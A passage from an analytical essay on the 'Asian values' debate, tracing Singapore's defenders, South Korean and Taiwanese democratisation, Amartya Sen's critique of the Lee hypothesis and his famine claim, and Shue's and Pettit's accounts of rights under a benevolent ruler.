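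By 1996, Kausikan, one of Singapore's ablest defenders, had dropped the simple form of the argument. In *An East Asian Approach to Human Rights* (1996), he called it "crude" and wrote that poverty cannot justify murder or torture. He kept the weaker claim that more political freedom does not necessarily bring growth, and that a government sometimes needs "a firm hand" to maintain the stability that growth requires. A critic can accept the first part of this claim, but whether a firm hand helps is a statistical question, which Sen later pursued.

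### South Korea and Taiwan, 1987–1996

South Korea and Taiwan tested the thesis better than any essay could, because both were developmental autocracies with a Confucian heritage.

Soldiers had dominated South Korea since a coup in 1961, and in May 1980 troops killed well over a hundred people while crushing an uprising in Gwangju. In January 1987 police tortured a student, Park Jong-chul, to death. Protests spread, and on 29 June Roh Tae-woo, the ruling party's candidate for president, agreed to a direct election. He won that December with 37 per cent of the vote, after Kim Dae-jung and another opposition leader, Kim Young-sam, ran against each other. Kim Young-sam won the next election, in 1992. In 1996 a court convicted Roh and his predecessor, Chun Doo-hwan, of crimes including the 1979 coup, and it also convicted Chun over the killings in Gwangju.

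The Kuomintang, or Nationalist Party, had ruled Taiwan under martial law since 1949. It tolerated the founding of an opposition party in 1986 and lifted martial law in July 1987. Members of parliament elected on the Chinese mainland in the 1940s kept their seats until 1991, and Taiwan first elected its whole legislature in 1992. In March 1996 Lee Teng-hui won the first direct presidential election with 54 per cent of the vote, while China fired missiles into the sea near the island.

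These events badly damaged the claim about culture. Two Confucian societies had adopted competitive elections, and in both, large numbers of people had demanded the change. When Zakaria asked whether ideas of democracy and individual rights would spread too, Lee said government in Korea and Taiwan would change but "will not end up like" the American or British systems. The systems do differ in their details, but South Koreans and Taiwanese gained the power to vote their rulers out.

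Defenders could instead read the two cases as proof that development comes first. Lee had said in Tokyo in November 1992 that a country must first have economic development, and that democracy may then follow. South Korea and Taiwan fit this sequence. Autocrats built up industry and schooling, a middle class grew, and elections came once income per head had reached about 3,500 US dollars in South Korea and 5,300 in Taiwan. Elections did no visible harm to growth, as both economies expanded by more than 5 per cent every year from 1987 to 1996. Kim's own optimism rested partly on similar reasoning, for he wrote that in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, where economic development had come first, democracy was "only a matter of time".

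The sequence does not show that autocracy was necessary for the growth, or that either country would have grown more slowly with elections from the start. Citing only the two successes leaves out cases that count against the theory, such as Burma and North Korea, which were also autocracies and stayed poor. The reading also suggests that the rulers planned the transition, but South Korea's generals gave way to street protests, though growth may have helped to produce those protests.

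A defender who argues that Confucian societies turn to democracy once they are rich enough must also concede that their culture was never the obstacle and that autocracy is a temporary stage. Singapore's income per head was already 11,900 dollars in 1990, more than double Taiwan's at the end of martial law. Zakaria noted in 1994 that it had overtaken Britain's. By the development-first argument, Singapore should already have become a democracy.

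Some of the critics' predictions also failed. Kim expected an economy based on information and technology to leave Asia "no practical alternative to democracy", but Singapore, still governed by the same party, has since become much richer than South Korea. He also claimed that most Asian countries were already democracies by 1990, which was a generous count. V-Dem now classes two of his examples, India and the Philippines, as electoral autocracies.

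### Sovereignty and selective criticism

Even a government with a bad human rights record can appeal to sovereignty to reject outside criticism. The argument is that each sovereign state has the right to choose its own political system, and that outsiders who use human rights to put pressure on a state violate that right, so their criticism has no standing. In the Bangkok Declaration, the governments asserted this right, stressed "non-interference in the internal affairs of States", and opposed making aid depend on human rights. Walsh called the declaration "more a manifesto about states rights than human rights".

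The governments did not apply this principle to everyone. In the same declaration they condemned apartheid and demanded an end to human rights violations in the Arab territories under Israeli occupation. If sovereignty barred all outside judgement, it would have protected South Africa too. To claim that protection for themselves while judging others, they needed a reason why outsiders were worse placed to judge Asia. They came closest to giving one in Article 8, where they accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds".

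Kausikan considered this a plain description of reality and blamed Western overreaction to it for much of the bitterness in Vienna. There, the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, warned against letting cultural relativism become "the last refuge of repression". The United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) kept the wording about particularities, requiring states to bear such differences in mind, but made it their duty to protect all human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. Asia's governments joined the consensus on the declaration.

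The NGOs answered that sovereignty belongs to the people. Green Left's *Human rights* reports their view that international solidarity with human rights campaigners "cannot be considered to be an encroachment" on sovereignty. A government that its people cannot vote out has no obvious right to invoke their freedom to choose a political system. Japan, then the world's largest aid donor, also dissented. Its delegate denied that concern over grave violations was interference, and said that Japan would take basic human rights into account when it gave aid.

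Defenders had a better case when they complained about double standards. In 1994 a Singapore court sentenced Michael Fay, an American teenager, to a caning for vandalism, and President Clinton's administration protested. Kausikan, citing a newspaper column, wrote that soon afterwards a tribal official in Oregon flogged a 17-year-old Native American girl whom no court had convicted, and that the American critics kept quiet. He contrasted the uproar over Fay with the Dutch government's response when Singapore hanged a Dutch citizen for drug trafficking that September, which was to oppose the death penalty but state that the trial had been correct. Kausikan also noted that Western states had been narrowing the right to asylum, so norms do not always evolve in a liberal direction.

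Inconsistent critics may still be right about a particular case. Their selectivity does matter when comparing states' rights records, because abuses that foreign journalists and governments ignore are less likely to be documented. That is a reason to check every state, including Singapore, by the same method.

Kausikan extended the defence to Singapore's prosecution of Christopher Lingle, an American who taught at a university there. In October 1994 Lingle wrote in the *International Herald Tribune* about "intolerant regimes in the region", some of which relied on "a compliant judiciary to bankrupt opposition politicians". The police questioned him, and a court convicted him and the newspaper of contempt. Lingle had named no country, so the prosecution depended on readers recognising Singapore in the description. Kausikan argued that Lingle had "obviously" meant a particular judiciary, and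 that Singapore had chosen to protect its judges from such attacks.

Kausikan did accept some outside judgement. In "Asia's Different Standard" (*Foreign Policy*, 1993), he wrote that the West had a right and even a duty to protest against genocide, murder, torture and slavery. He thought international law left more room for interpretation on detention without trial, capital punishment and press controls. In 1996 he proposed that the universal core might consist of the rights that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not let states suspend even in an emergency. Those include the rights to life, to freedom from torture and to freedom of thought and religion, but not free speech, free assembly, the vote or the general right to liberty. Because that last right is left out, a state could hold someone like Chia without trial for 22 years and still meet this standard.

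### Good government

The remaining claim is about how to judge governments. In his 1993 essay Kausikan suggested that popular pressure in East and South-East Asia was less for democracy than for honest and efficient administration that could provide security and a rising standard of living. His article of 1996 turns this into a general test, which he summed up as "what works". Put as an argument, it runs:

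1. A government's first duty is to govern fairly and increase the general welfare.
2. Political institutions are means to that end, so people should judge them by how well they perform.
3. Some governments that face little electoral competition perform better than some that face a lot.
4. So, on that test, the former are preferable.

It does not depend on where a country is or what its people believe about family and order. Kausikan wrote that the important question was "not even about what is distinctively 'Asian'" in any set of values.

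The claims about development and sovereignty can also be stated as general rules, but they then justify more than their defenders could accept. The rule that poor countries should put liberty second would have excused many dictators who delivered no growth. When Zakaria asked whether countries elsewhere could succeed by copying East Asia's economic policies, Lee answered that they would go more slowly without a culture of learning, thrift and hard work, so his faith in the model rested on a premise about Asia. The rule that outsiders may not judge would have covered apartheid, and the governments in Bangkok avoided that result only by appealing to regional differences. Someone who defends the claim about good government does not have to excuse failed dictatorships, because they did not govern well.

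That is why this claim outlasted the others. Kausikan (1997) gave *Hong Kong, Singapore, and “Asian Values”* the subtitle "Governance That Works". Lee Hsien Loong relied on the claim when he defended one-party dominance in 2014, and the philosopher Daniel Bell later developed a fuller version in his defence of political meritocracy. The comparison argument has the same structure but puts the protection of rights in place of the general welfare.

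Kim objected that policies to protect people from social change will never be effective "if imposed without consent", and that public debate would strengthen them. This is not always true, since Singapore's housing programme worked even though landowners had little say in it. His objection is more persuasive as a point about information, because citizens have fewer ways to find out whether their government works as well as it claims when newspapers need a yearly licence and critics of the judges risk prosecution.

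Goh Chok Tong, by then prime minister, answered the demand for consent by describing the government as a trustee. In a September 1995 speech at Williams College, which Kausikan quotes at length, he said that Singapore's government acts as "a custodian of the people's welfare" and uses its own judgement about their long-term interests, even when its policies are unpopular. He took its victory in every election since 1959 as evidence that it had been honest and competent. But a legal trustee answers to a court, which can examine his conduct and remove him. Since 1989, Singapore's courts had been unable to review whether the government had good reason to detain someone under the Internal Security Act.

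Kausikan, too, made accountability through "periodic free and fair elections" a condition of good government. He wrote that Singaporeans who disliked the limits on speech or the use of caning could vote the government out, and that they had not done so. He therefore defended Singapore on the assumption that it was not an autocracy. If the Bertelsmann Stiftung's later judgment that Singapore's elections are unfair is correct, Singapore does not meet his condition.

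## Sen's critique, 1997–1999

By 1996 Singapore's defenders were relying less on culture than on results. Amartya Sen, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1998, disputed both arguments. *Human Rights and Asian Values* (Sen, 1997), a lecture in New York, denied that repression had made East Asia rich and that liberty is foreign to Asian traditions. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999), an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, set out what he thought democracy was good for. Sen nonetheless called Singapore's economic development and multicultural harmony exceptional in *Beyond the Crisis*, a lecture he gave there in 1999.

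### The Lee hypothesis

The "Lee hypothesis" is Sen's name for Lee Kuan Yew's claim that authoritarian rule promotes economic growth. Its supporters usually cite South Korea, Singapore and China after its reforms of 1979, which all grew faster than freer countries such as India, Jamaica and Costa Rica. Sen answered that one could as easily cite Botswana, a democracy with one of the best growth records in the world. Because a few selected cases can't settle the question, he turned to statistical studies of many countries, including work by the economist Robert Barro and the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Some studies found a weak negative relation between political rights and growth, and others a strong positive one. Given these mixed results, Sen thought it "hard to reject" the hypothesis that there is no relation.

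Sen needed to show only that authoritarian rule does not raise growth on average, because he held that political liberty is valuable in itself. A country that gains no growth by giving up liberty has no economic reason to do so. But an average effect of zero across many countries does not mean zero effect in each of them. Sen himself wrote that the relation seems to depend on many other circumstances. Authoritarian rule could have helped growth in Singapore while harming it in Burma, so the statistics do not refute the narrower claim that it helped in Singapore.

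Economists broadly agreed on which policies had helped East Asian economies succeed: openness to competition, use of world markets, mass schooling, land reform, and public incentives for investment and exports. Sen saw no reason to think that any of these required repression.

Sen's argument about schooling was well supported. In Singapore he described early spending on education and health as an "eastern strategy" that Japan had pioneered. A third of Japanese army recruits could not read in 1893, and by 1906 nearly all could. Japan was hardly a democracy in those years, so Kerala, an Indian state of about 30 million people with elected governments, is better evidence for his point. Kerala had a higher literacy rate than any Chinese province. Between 1979 and 1991, its fertility rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8 children per woman without compulsion, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 under the one-child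 policy. Sen credited women's education for much of the fall in both places.

Sen's argument is weaker on land and labour. Voters may reject a policy even if it is compatible with democracy. Sen's list omits the cheap land and quiet unions that Lee secured through compulsory purchase and detention, but foreign manufacturers probably valued both. An elected government with strong opponents might have had to pay landowners more and compromise with the unions, and Singapore might have grown more slowly. Even so, to answer Sen, Lee's defenders must say which acts of repression contributed to growth, and how. It is hard to see how keeping Chia Thye Poh in custody until 1989 attracted foreign investment.

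### Liberty in Asian and Western traditions

Asia contains about 60 per cent of the world's people, and Sen thought that only someone looking from Europe would treat it as a unit. Lee had confined his claim to East Asia, but Sen thought that region was also too varied to treat as a unit. His almanac listed 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among Japan's 124 million people, so many Japanese must have been both.

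Variety does not settle the matter, as Sen recognised, since societies that differ in most respects could still share a distrust of liberty. To test this he divided the modern idea of liberty into two parts:

1. Personal freedom is important for the people who "matter" in a good society.
2. Everyone matters, and so everyone should have similar freedom.

Sen divided the idea of freedom for all into two parts: personal freedom is valuable, and everyone should have it equally. He argued that before the Enlightenment nobody in Europe or Asia had championed the full idea in its modern sense. Aristotle, for example, defended freedom for free men but not for women or slaves. A fair comparison would therefore set ancient Asian texts against old Western texts, rather than modern Western liberalism, and examine whether each tradition contains the two parts.

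Kautilya, who wrote the Indian treatise on government *Arthashastra*, had only the first part. Sen placed him in the fourth century BC, though many scholars now date the text several centuries later. Kautilya advised kings on how to get their way with opponents, and he accepted slavery, but he prescribed penalties, some of them heavy, for taking upper-class people into bondage. He wanted the king to help the lower orders when they were destitute but to allow them very little liberty. Sen thought this restriction "not wildly different" from Aristotle's.

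The emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, came much closer to the second part. Horrified by his war against the kingdom of Kalinga, he became a Buddhist and had inscriptions carved across his empire. In them he told people to honour one another's sects and promised "non-injury, restraint, impartiality, and mild behaviour" to all creatures, including the "forest people", tribes who lived outside settled farming. Sen was a little generous to him, because in the inscription where Ashoka regrets the war, he also reminds the forest people that he still has the power to punish them.

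Akbar, the Mughal emperor from 1556 to 1605, ordered that nobody should interfere with a man on account of religion, and that Hindus who had been forced to become Muslims as children could return to their old faith. The Inquisition was active in Europe at the time. But Akbar also ordered his officials to take a Hindu woman back to her father by force if she left home for a Muslim lover.

Confucius matters most here because Lee and other defenders of Asian values relied on him. When asked how to serve a prince, Confucius answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." When told of a man so upright that he had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep, he replied that among his people fathers and sons cover up for each other. Sen took the story to show that loyalty to family can conflict with obedience to the state, though defenders of Asian values treat the two as one outlook. Sen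 claimed only that Confucius was no more authoritarian than Plato or St Augustine, not that he was a democrat.

These examples refute the claim that liberty is foreign to Asia, but they are weaker evidence against the milder claim that such ideas had less influence in Asia than in Europe. For many centuries nobody in India could read Ashoka's inscriptions, until James Prinsep, a British official, deciphered the script in the 1830s. Old texts also cannot show what Singaporeans or Koreans believed in 1997.

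### What surveys found later

In 2011 the political scientist Christian Welzel tested the Asian values thesis with the World Values Survey, which uses the same questions in dozens of countries. He measured "emancipative values", which combine support for personal autonomy, equality between the sexes and a say for ordinary people. People in Asia held these values less strongly than people in the West, but education and development strengthened them in both places in much the same way. People who held them also tended to have a more liberal understanding of democracy. His results support Kim Dae-jung's expectation that modern life would make Asians more individualistic. Eduard Bomhoff and Mary Gu objected in 2012 that a closely related index did not fit East Asia well, so the size of the gap depends partly on how one measures it.

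The Asian Barometer, a set of national surveys that began in 2001, found that most people in most of the countries it covered wanted democracy. Many of them also agreed that government leaders are like the head of a family and that everyone should follow their decisions. In later rounds, interviewers asked what was essential to democracy, and many respondents chose good government or social equality over elections and free speech. These answers contradict the view that Asians reject democracy, but fit better with Kausikan's view that people in the region mainly wanted honest and competent administration.

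Sen defined a universal value as one that people anywhere may have reason to see as valuable, whether or not they already do, so his argument did not depend on what the surveys found. He pointed out that Gandhi called non-violence a universal value while knowing that people everywhere were violent. Sen developed the idea further in *The Global Status of Human Rights* (2012), where a claim about human rights counts as universal if it would survive open and informed discussion. This makes it difficult for a censor to cite public opinion in defence of censorship, because the public has not heard the other side.

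The definition also carries the risk that anyone who uses it can dismiss every disagreement as uninformed, so that no evidence could count against democracy. Sen partly avoided this risk by citing cases where people had a real choice. In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. In 1977 she called an election, fought largely over the emergency, and one of the poorest electorates in the world voted her out.

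### Three reasons to value democracy

In his 1999 article Sen gave three reasons why democracy is valuable. It has intrinsic value because taking part in political life is part of a good life, and people lose something when the state shuts them out, even if it treats them well. It has instrumental value because rulers who need votes and face criticism have a reason to listen. It has constructive value because people work out what they need by arguing with one another. Sen's example was again the falling birth rate in Kerala, where public debate had persuaded many couples that a small family was a happy one.

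An autocrat who governs well can sometimes deliver what democracy's instrumental value is supposed to secure, and can supply some of its constructive value, but none of its intrinsic value. Singapore's government, for example, housed its people without needing their votes to do it. The committee on Shared Values also consulted people, but the government sets the limits of such discussion.

In a discussion of Sen's work published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, one speaker granted that voters may block painful measures that their country needs, but said that believers in rights accept this and remain committed to democratic rights. Sen agreed that democracy's intrinsic value was important, but he spent most of his effort on showing that democracy also produces better results.

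### The famine claim

Sen's best-known evidence is about famine. As a child in Bengal, he saw the famine of 1943. In both the lecture and the article, he wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred "in any independent and democratic country with a relatively free press". He argued that elections and a free press force governments to prevent disasters, and he called this general effect the protective role of democracy.

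His explanation begins with the fact that a famine rarely affects more than 5 per cent of a population and almost never more than 10 per cent. Food may even be plentiful. People starve because they have lost the income to buy it, for instance when a drought leaves farm labourers without work. A government can therefore stop most famines fairly cheaply by paying the victims to build roads or dig wells. In a democracy it has strong reasons to do so:

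1. Newspapers report the first signs of hunger.
2. Opposition politicians blame the government.
3. Ministers, who must soon face the voters, start the public works.
4. The victims earn wages and buy food, and traders bring it to them.

In the 1880s, officials in British India drew up Famine Codes that prescribed relief works. But in 1943 the governor of Bengal told the viceroy that he had not declared a famine because he would then have had to provide the relief. Between 1.5 and 3 million people died. After independence, India kept the relief procedure and also held elections. When drought struck the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed huge numbers of people on public works, and Sen counted this as a famine prevented.

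China's famine of 1958–61, the largest in recorded history, followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise the countryside through giant communes. By 1960 the grain harvest per head was 30 per cent below its earlier level. Local officials were afraid to report failure and exaggerated their harvests, so the leaders believed they had about 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. The state took 28 per cent of the harvest in 1959, up from 17 per cent two years earlier, and its net grain exports rose to 4.2 million tonnes while villagers starved. Sen used estimates of between 16.5 and 29.5 million deaths. China had a good system for distributing food, but no newspaper or opposition party could say that the policy was killing people, and it went uncorrected for three years. Mao came close to admitting this in 1962, when he told officials, "Without democracy you have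 no understanding of what is happening down below." By democracy he meant discussion under Communist rule, not elections.

Critics have attacked both the wording and the truth of Sen's claim. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, discussed the suspicion that Sen had worded the claim to rule out counterexamples. "Independent" excludes Bengal in 1943 and Ireland in the 1840s, which the parliament in London governed. "Substantial" excludes small famines. "Relatively free" leaves room to argue about almost any newspaper. The post used Zimbabwe as its test because Sen had praised the country for feeding its people through the droughts of the early 1980s. It argued that Zimbabwe was still a democracy in 2005 by the standard Sen seemed to be using, so he could not exclude it if people there began to starve.

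Zimbabwe is also an awkward example because, in the years for which Sen praised it, its army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where many people supported the opposition. In 1984 the government stopped food relief in part of that region. An elected government can prevent a national famine and still commit atrocities against a minority.

Four other cases put more direct pressure on the rule.

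- **Bihar, India, 1966–67.** Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, argued that this was a famine in Sen's own model democracy. The economist Jean Drèze, Sen's regular co-author, had listed it as a famine averted in *Famine Prevention in India*, which examines the state's mortality figures.
- **Bangladesh, 1974.** The government had won an election the year before. The official death toll was 26,000, and some estimates exceed a million. The following January the government abolished multiparty politics.
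- **Malawi, 2002.** Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, found that people starved although the country had a free press, competing parties and a government that paid close attention to food. He blamed a quarrel with the foreign donors on whom that government depended.
- **Niger, 2005.** Critics also cite this food crisis under an elected government, though people disagree about whether it was a famine at all.

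The mechanism can fail, as it did in Malawi and Bihar. Malawi's government had the motive to act but lacked the means. In Bihar, the mechanism failed even though newspapers had publicised the hunger. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*, which compares freedom of expression with the dates of famines in seven countries, calls Bihar a clear exception to India's improvement after 1947. It cites the political scientists Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer, who argue that the people affected were few and had little political influence, so ministers could neglect them at little political risk. If that is right, votes protect people roughly in proportion to how much politicians need them, which is a serious weakness in any protection meant to cover unpopular minorities.

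Bangladesh's 1974 famine is the hardest case for Sen's absolute rule that famines don't occur in democracies. His defenders can reply that Bangladesh's democracy was two or three years old and already failing, but each such qualification makes the rule harder to refute and less informative. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that elections and a free press make mass starvation much less likely, and that no established democracy has had a famine anything like China's.

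Even the weaker claim has little bearing on Singapore's record. Most autocracies have no famine in most years, and a rich port that can import its food is at very little risk of one. Sen argued that people may not miss the protection of democracy until something goes badly wrong. The claim is therefore about how safe Singaporeans would be if their government made a terrible mistake.

### Ordinary deaths in India and China

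Sen also published the strongest evidence against his own side. In 1989 he and Drèze compared ordinary mortality in India and China. In the mid-1980s about 12 in every 1,000 Indians died each year, against 7 in every 1,000 Chinese. In India's population of 781 million, that difference came to about 3.9 million additional deaths a year. India, they wrote, seemed to "fill its cupboard with more skeletons every eight years" than China had in its years of famine. That holds even on the highest estimate of famine deaths. On a middle estimate of 23 million, India's additional deaths passed the famine's total in about six years.

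The method is rough, since death rates depend on how old a population is, but other figures support the same conclusion. Life expectancy in the two countries was similar around 1950. By about 1980 it had reached the mid-60s in China and only the low to mid-50s in India. China had sent medical workers into the villages and had more than twice as many doctors per person as India. Faster economic growth was not the main reason for the gap, because Chinese villagers had little more grain per head in the late 1970s than in the late 1950s.

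Judged by lives saved, China's government did better than India's over this period. But Sen had several reasons for thinking that the comparison did not refute him.

Famine and chronic hunger are different problems, and democracy protects people from the disasters that voters notice. Starvation deaths make headlines, and a minister who ignores them risks losing office, but Indian journalists and opposition parties gave little attention to children who died of diarrhoea in an ordinary year. Sen and Drèze hoped that the press and the opposition would learn to treat chronic hunger as a scandal too.

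Kerala had the same constitution and free press as the rest of India, but by the mid-1990s its infant mortality was lower than China's, at 16 per 1,000 for girls and 17 for boys, compared with 33 and 28 in China. The rest of India therefore fell short of China because it neglected schools and clinics, not because it was democratic. The comparison is fair evidence that a democracy can achieve such results, but weaker evidence that democracy brings them about, because most Indian states had held elections for four decades without matching Kerala.

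China's advantage also depended on what its leaders happened to want. After 1979 they put growth first and broke up the communes that had paid for rural health care. The share of rural production brigades with cooperative health insurance fell from 90 per cent in 1977 to about 34 per cent in 1985, and villagers who lost their insurance could not defend it by voting. The long fall in the death rate stopped even though farm output was rising fast. Drèze and Sen also cited estimates that deaths among infant girls had increased, and they suspected that the one-child policy was a cause. The official figures are unreliable, and better reporting may explain part of the change.

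The Chinese state took grain from starving people, whereas India's governments failed to provide clean water and clinics. Many people consider taking the grain a worse violation of rights, even if failing to provide those services kills more people. Someone who gives socio-economic rights full weight may disagree. Whether India's rights record in those decades looks better or worse than China's therefore depends on how much weight one gives to survival, and Sen's argument about famine does not settle that question.

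### The Asian financial crisis

In July 1997, two months after Sen's New York lecture, Thailand ran out of the reserves it needed to support its currency. Panic spread to Indonesia, South Korea and other countries whose economies had grown fast for decades. Sen used the crisis in two ways.

In *Beyond the Crisis*, Sen blamed the Asian financial crisis partly on secret dealings between officials, banks and favoured business families, and argued that democratic critics would have exposed many of the bad loans. Martin (1998) reported in *Asian Values, American Priorities* that Sen had pointed to Taiwan, which he considered the strongest democracy in the region, as a place that had largely escaped the crisis.

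This part of the argument is weak. Sen said that neither Indonesia nor South Korea had had a working democracy "over the relevant decades", but South Koreans had been choosing their presidents in competitive elections since 1987. Thailand had an elected government too. Singapore's recession was fairly mild. Its economy shrank by about 2 per cent in 1998, compared with about 13 per cent for Indonesia's. Both the places that escaped lightly and those that suffered most included a democracy and an autocracy. Honest banking supervision may have mattered a good deal, but Singapore had that without free elections.

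Sen also used the crisis to argue that people share in growth but suffer unequally in a downturn. A 10 per cent fall in national income is bearable if everyone shares it, but not if it is concentrated on those who have just lost their jobs. In Indonesia, which Suharto had ruled since the 1960s, the newly poor had no effective way of making the government listen. Protests and riots followed, and Suharto resigned in May 1998. South Koreans elected Kim Dae-jung in December 1997, and his government extended unemployment insurance to many more workers. Sen praised South Korea's response but noted that the country had entered the crisis without a proper safety net. Ten years of elections had not produced one, and voters seem to have demanded protection only after they needed it.

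### Tolerant emperors and their heirs

Sen's critique removes much of the support for the Asian values thesis, but it does not refute the idea of a rights-respecting autocracy, and his own examples even favour it. Ashoka and Akbar were absolute rulers. If they were as tolerant as Sen believed, a ruler whom nobody can vote out may respect religious freedom better than most governments of his time. Sen noted that parts of Europe would not readily have tolerated the rights Akbar recognised.

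The later history of Akbar's dynasty shows how weak such rights are. Akbar had abolished the *jizya*, a tax on non-Muslims, in 1564. When his grandson Shah Jahan fell ill in 1657, Shah Jahan's sons fought over the throne. The eldest, Dara Shikoh, studied Hindu philosophy and had helped translate some Hindu scriptures into Persian. His brother Aurangzeb defeated and killed him, and imprisoned their father for life. In Sen's judgement, Aurangzeb as emperor violated many of what people would now call the basic rights of Hindus. Some historians think his reputation is too harsh, and he employed more Hindus in high office than Akbar had. But he brought back the *jizya* in 1679, and his subjects had no legal means of stopping him. One of them, perhaps the Hindu king Shivaji, wrote to tell him that the tax was "repugnant to justice". Aurangzeb's own son protested against his intolerance and joined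 a rebellion, which Aurangzeb crushed.

Sen mentioned Aurangzeb as an exception, to show that most of the Mughals were tolerant. That is a reasonable way to judge a dynasty, and the exemption from the *jizya* lasted 115 years, longer than most of today's democracies have existed. But in 1657, after more than ninety years without the tax, a Hindu merchant still could not know whether his children would have to pay it, because that depended on whether Aurangzeb or one of his brothers won the war of succession.

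## Philosophers on rights under a benevolent ruler, since 1980

Since 1980, several philosophers have asked whether people who live well under a ruler nobody can remove have rights, or whether the ruler merely chooses to treat them well. The Hindu merchant of 1657, for example, had never paid the *jizya*, but did he have a right to be free of the tax, or had a series of emperors merely chosen not to collect it?

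Part of the puzzle is that "having a right" can mean two things. In one sense, people have moral rights whatever their government does. A slave has a right not to be beaten, whether his master is cruel or gentle, and people under a benevolent ruler have rights in that sense too. In another sense, a person has a right only if institutions secure it, as when historians say that Swiss women had no right to vote in national elections until 1971. The dispute is about what it takes to secure a right, and whether a ruler who cannot be removed can do it.

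### Shue on rights as guarantees

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue gave an influential definition of a moral right. He wrote that it provides the rational basis for a justified demand that society guarantee the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. A person with a right can therefore insist on the thing, and need not beg for it or feel grateful. The guarantee requires other people to have made arrangements, usually laws but sometimes firm social customs, that protect her against common and serious dangers. A promise on paper is not enough, because a journalist does not enjoy free speech if the police arrest her in spite of the constitution, and neither is luck. The guarantee need not be perfect. A right to physical security requires police and courts, but does not require the state to prevent every murder. Pogge (1995), in *How should human rights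 be conceived?*, similarly held that calling something a human right means claiming that every society ought to give all its members "secure access" to it.

Shue called a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. Physical security is basic, since a woman who risks a beating for attending a meeting does not enjoy freedom of assembly. So is subsistence. Some governments were already putting development before liberty when Shue wrote. Suppose such a government does feed everyone. Shue argued that its people still lack something:

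1. To enjoy a right to food is to have a guaranteed supply that one can demand.
2. Officials who neglect or steal the supply are a standard threat to it.
3. A guarantee against that threat requires some effective way for hungry people to make officials respond.
4. So people with no influence over the institutions that feed them may have food, but they do not enjoy a right to it.

The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack, in Reason's *Wrong about Rights*, complained that Shue was certain of this conclusion but vague about what participation meant. The complaint is fair, and the vagueness helps the benevolent ruler's case. Shue meant real influence over basic institutions and policies, which he did not equate with voting. Singapore's members of parliament hold weekly sessions where residents ask for help with housing, fines or benefits, and the member writes to the agency concerned. This may well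 be an effective way for a family with a dispute over its flat to make officials respond, but it is of little use to someone the cabinet itself has decided to detain.

### Pettit on the kind master

Isaiah Berlin, in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), defined "negative" freedom as the absence of interference by others. He saw that such freedom does not require democracy, and wrote that minorities and original thinkers arguably suffered less persecution in Frederick the Great's Prussia than in many democracies. Liggett (2013), in *Philip Pettit's unresolved ambivalence between liberalism and communitarianism*, likewise holds that freedom as non-interference is compatible in principle with benevolent authoritarianism.

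The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this counts against Berlin's definition. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived the Roman idea that a free person has no master, or no "boss", as he put it to the online magazine Persuasion. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he explains that the Romans' model of unfreedom was the slave, "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other", and calls such subjection domination.

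Pettit's modern example is Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has great power over her, but he denies her nothing and does not interfere with her choices. According to Prospect's *Book review*, Pettit denies that Nora is free, because she lives under Torvald's thumb. One reason to agree is that his mood could change. Even if it never does, Nora has to keep him in a good mood, so she watches what she says. Similarly, an editor in Singapore whose newspaper needs a yearly licence may print everything she wants for twenty years, but the need to keep the licence may have shaped what she wanted to print, which a record of interference would not show.

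In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argued that a state does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, both through elections and through courts, ombudsmen and other means of contesting decisions. A ruler whom the people cannot remove or effectively challenge fails this test, however well he behaves.

Critics reply that the standard is impossible to meet. Niko Kolodny has challenged the central place Pettit gives non-domination in deciding what the state should do. Other critics point out that even in a democracy, a large enough group could always combine to take away a person's freedom, so if the mere power to interfere makes someone a master, everyone has a master. Pettit can answer that a scattered multitude is not an agent and has no will that anyone is subject to. But majorities sometimes organise, and then a person is protected only if enough people are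 unwilling to join in or ready to resist.

This objection makes a democracy and a benevolent autocracy less different, because it means that people's rights depend on somebody's good will in both. They still differ in how many people have to turn bad for an abuse to succeed. Where voters, judges, soldiers and journalists can each obstruct it, many have to do so at about the same time, whereas if others reliably obey an autocrat, only the autocrat has to.

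Shue and Pettit would disagree about a ruler who was certain to remain kind. If security means only a low probability of losing what one has a right to, which is one way to read Pogge's phrase, this ruler's subjects have it, but Pettit would still call them unfree. The disagreement matters less in practice because nobody can be certain what a ruler will want in the future, let alone what his successor will want.

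### Habits and courts as guarantees

A ruler's settled habit makes good treatment predictable, but it cannot be the whole guarantee, because it gives no protection if he changes his mind or dies, which is one standard threat. A habit that other people share can still protect people when that happens. If every tax collector and soldier in 1679 had considered a tax on Hindus unthinkable, Aurangzeb would have found nobody to collect it. The restraint would then have been a social custom of the kind Shue accepts. Singapore's intolerance of bribery may be such a custom by now, because so many officials share it. Restraint in detaining critics is not, because a few ministers make the decision.

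An independent court protects rights better than a ruler's habit of respecting them, because judges can order what the ruler does not want. Singapore's courts can protect people from a dishonest business partner or an official who exceeds his powers, but they are much weaker against a determined cabinet. In 2015 the Court of Appeal freed an alleged match-fixer whom the government was holding without trial under a criminal law statute, but the police re-arrested him within days. If a judgment threatens the power to detain people without trial, a cabinet with two-thirds of parliament can change the law, as it did in 1989 after *Chng Suan Tze*.

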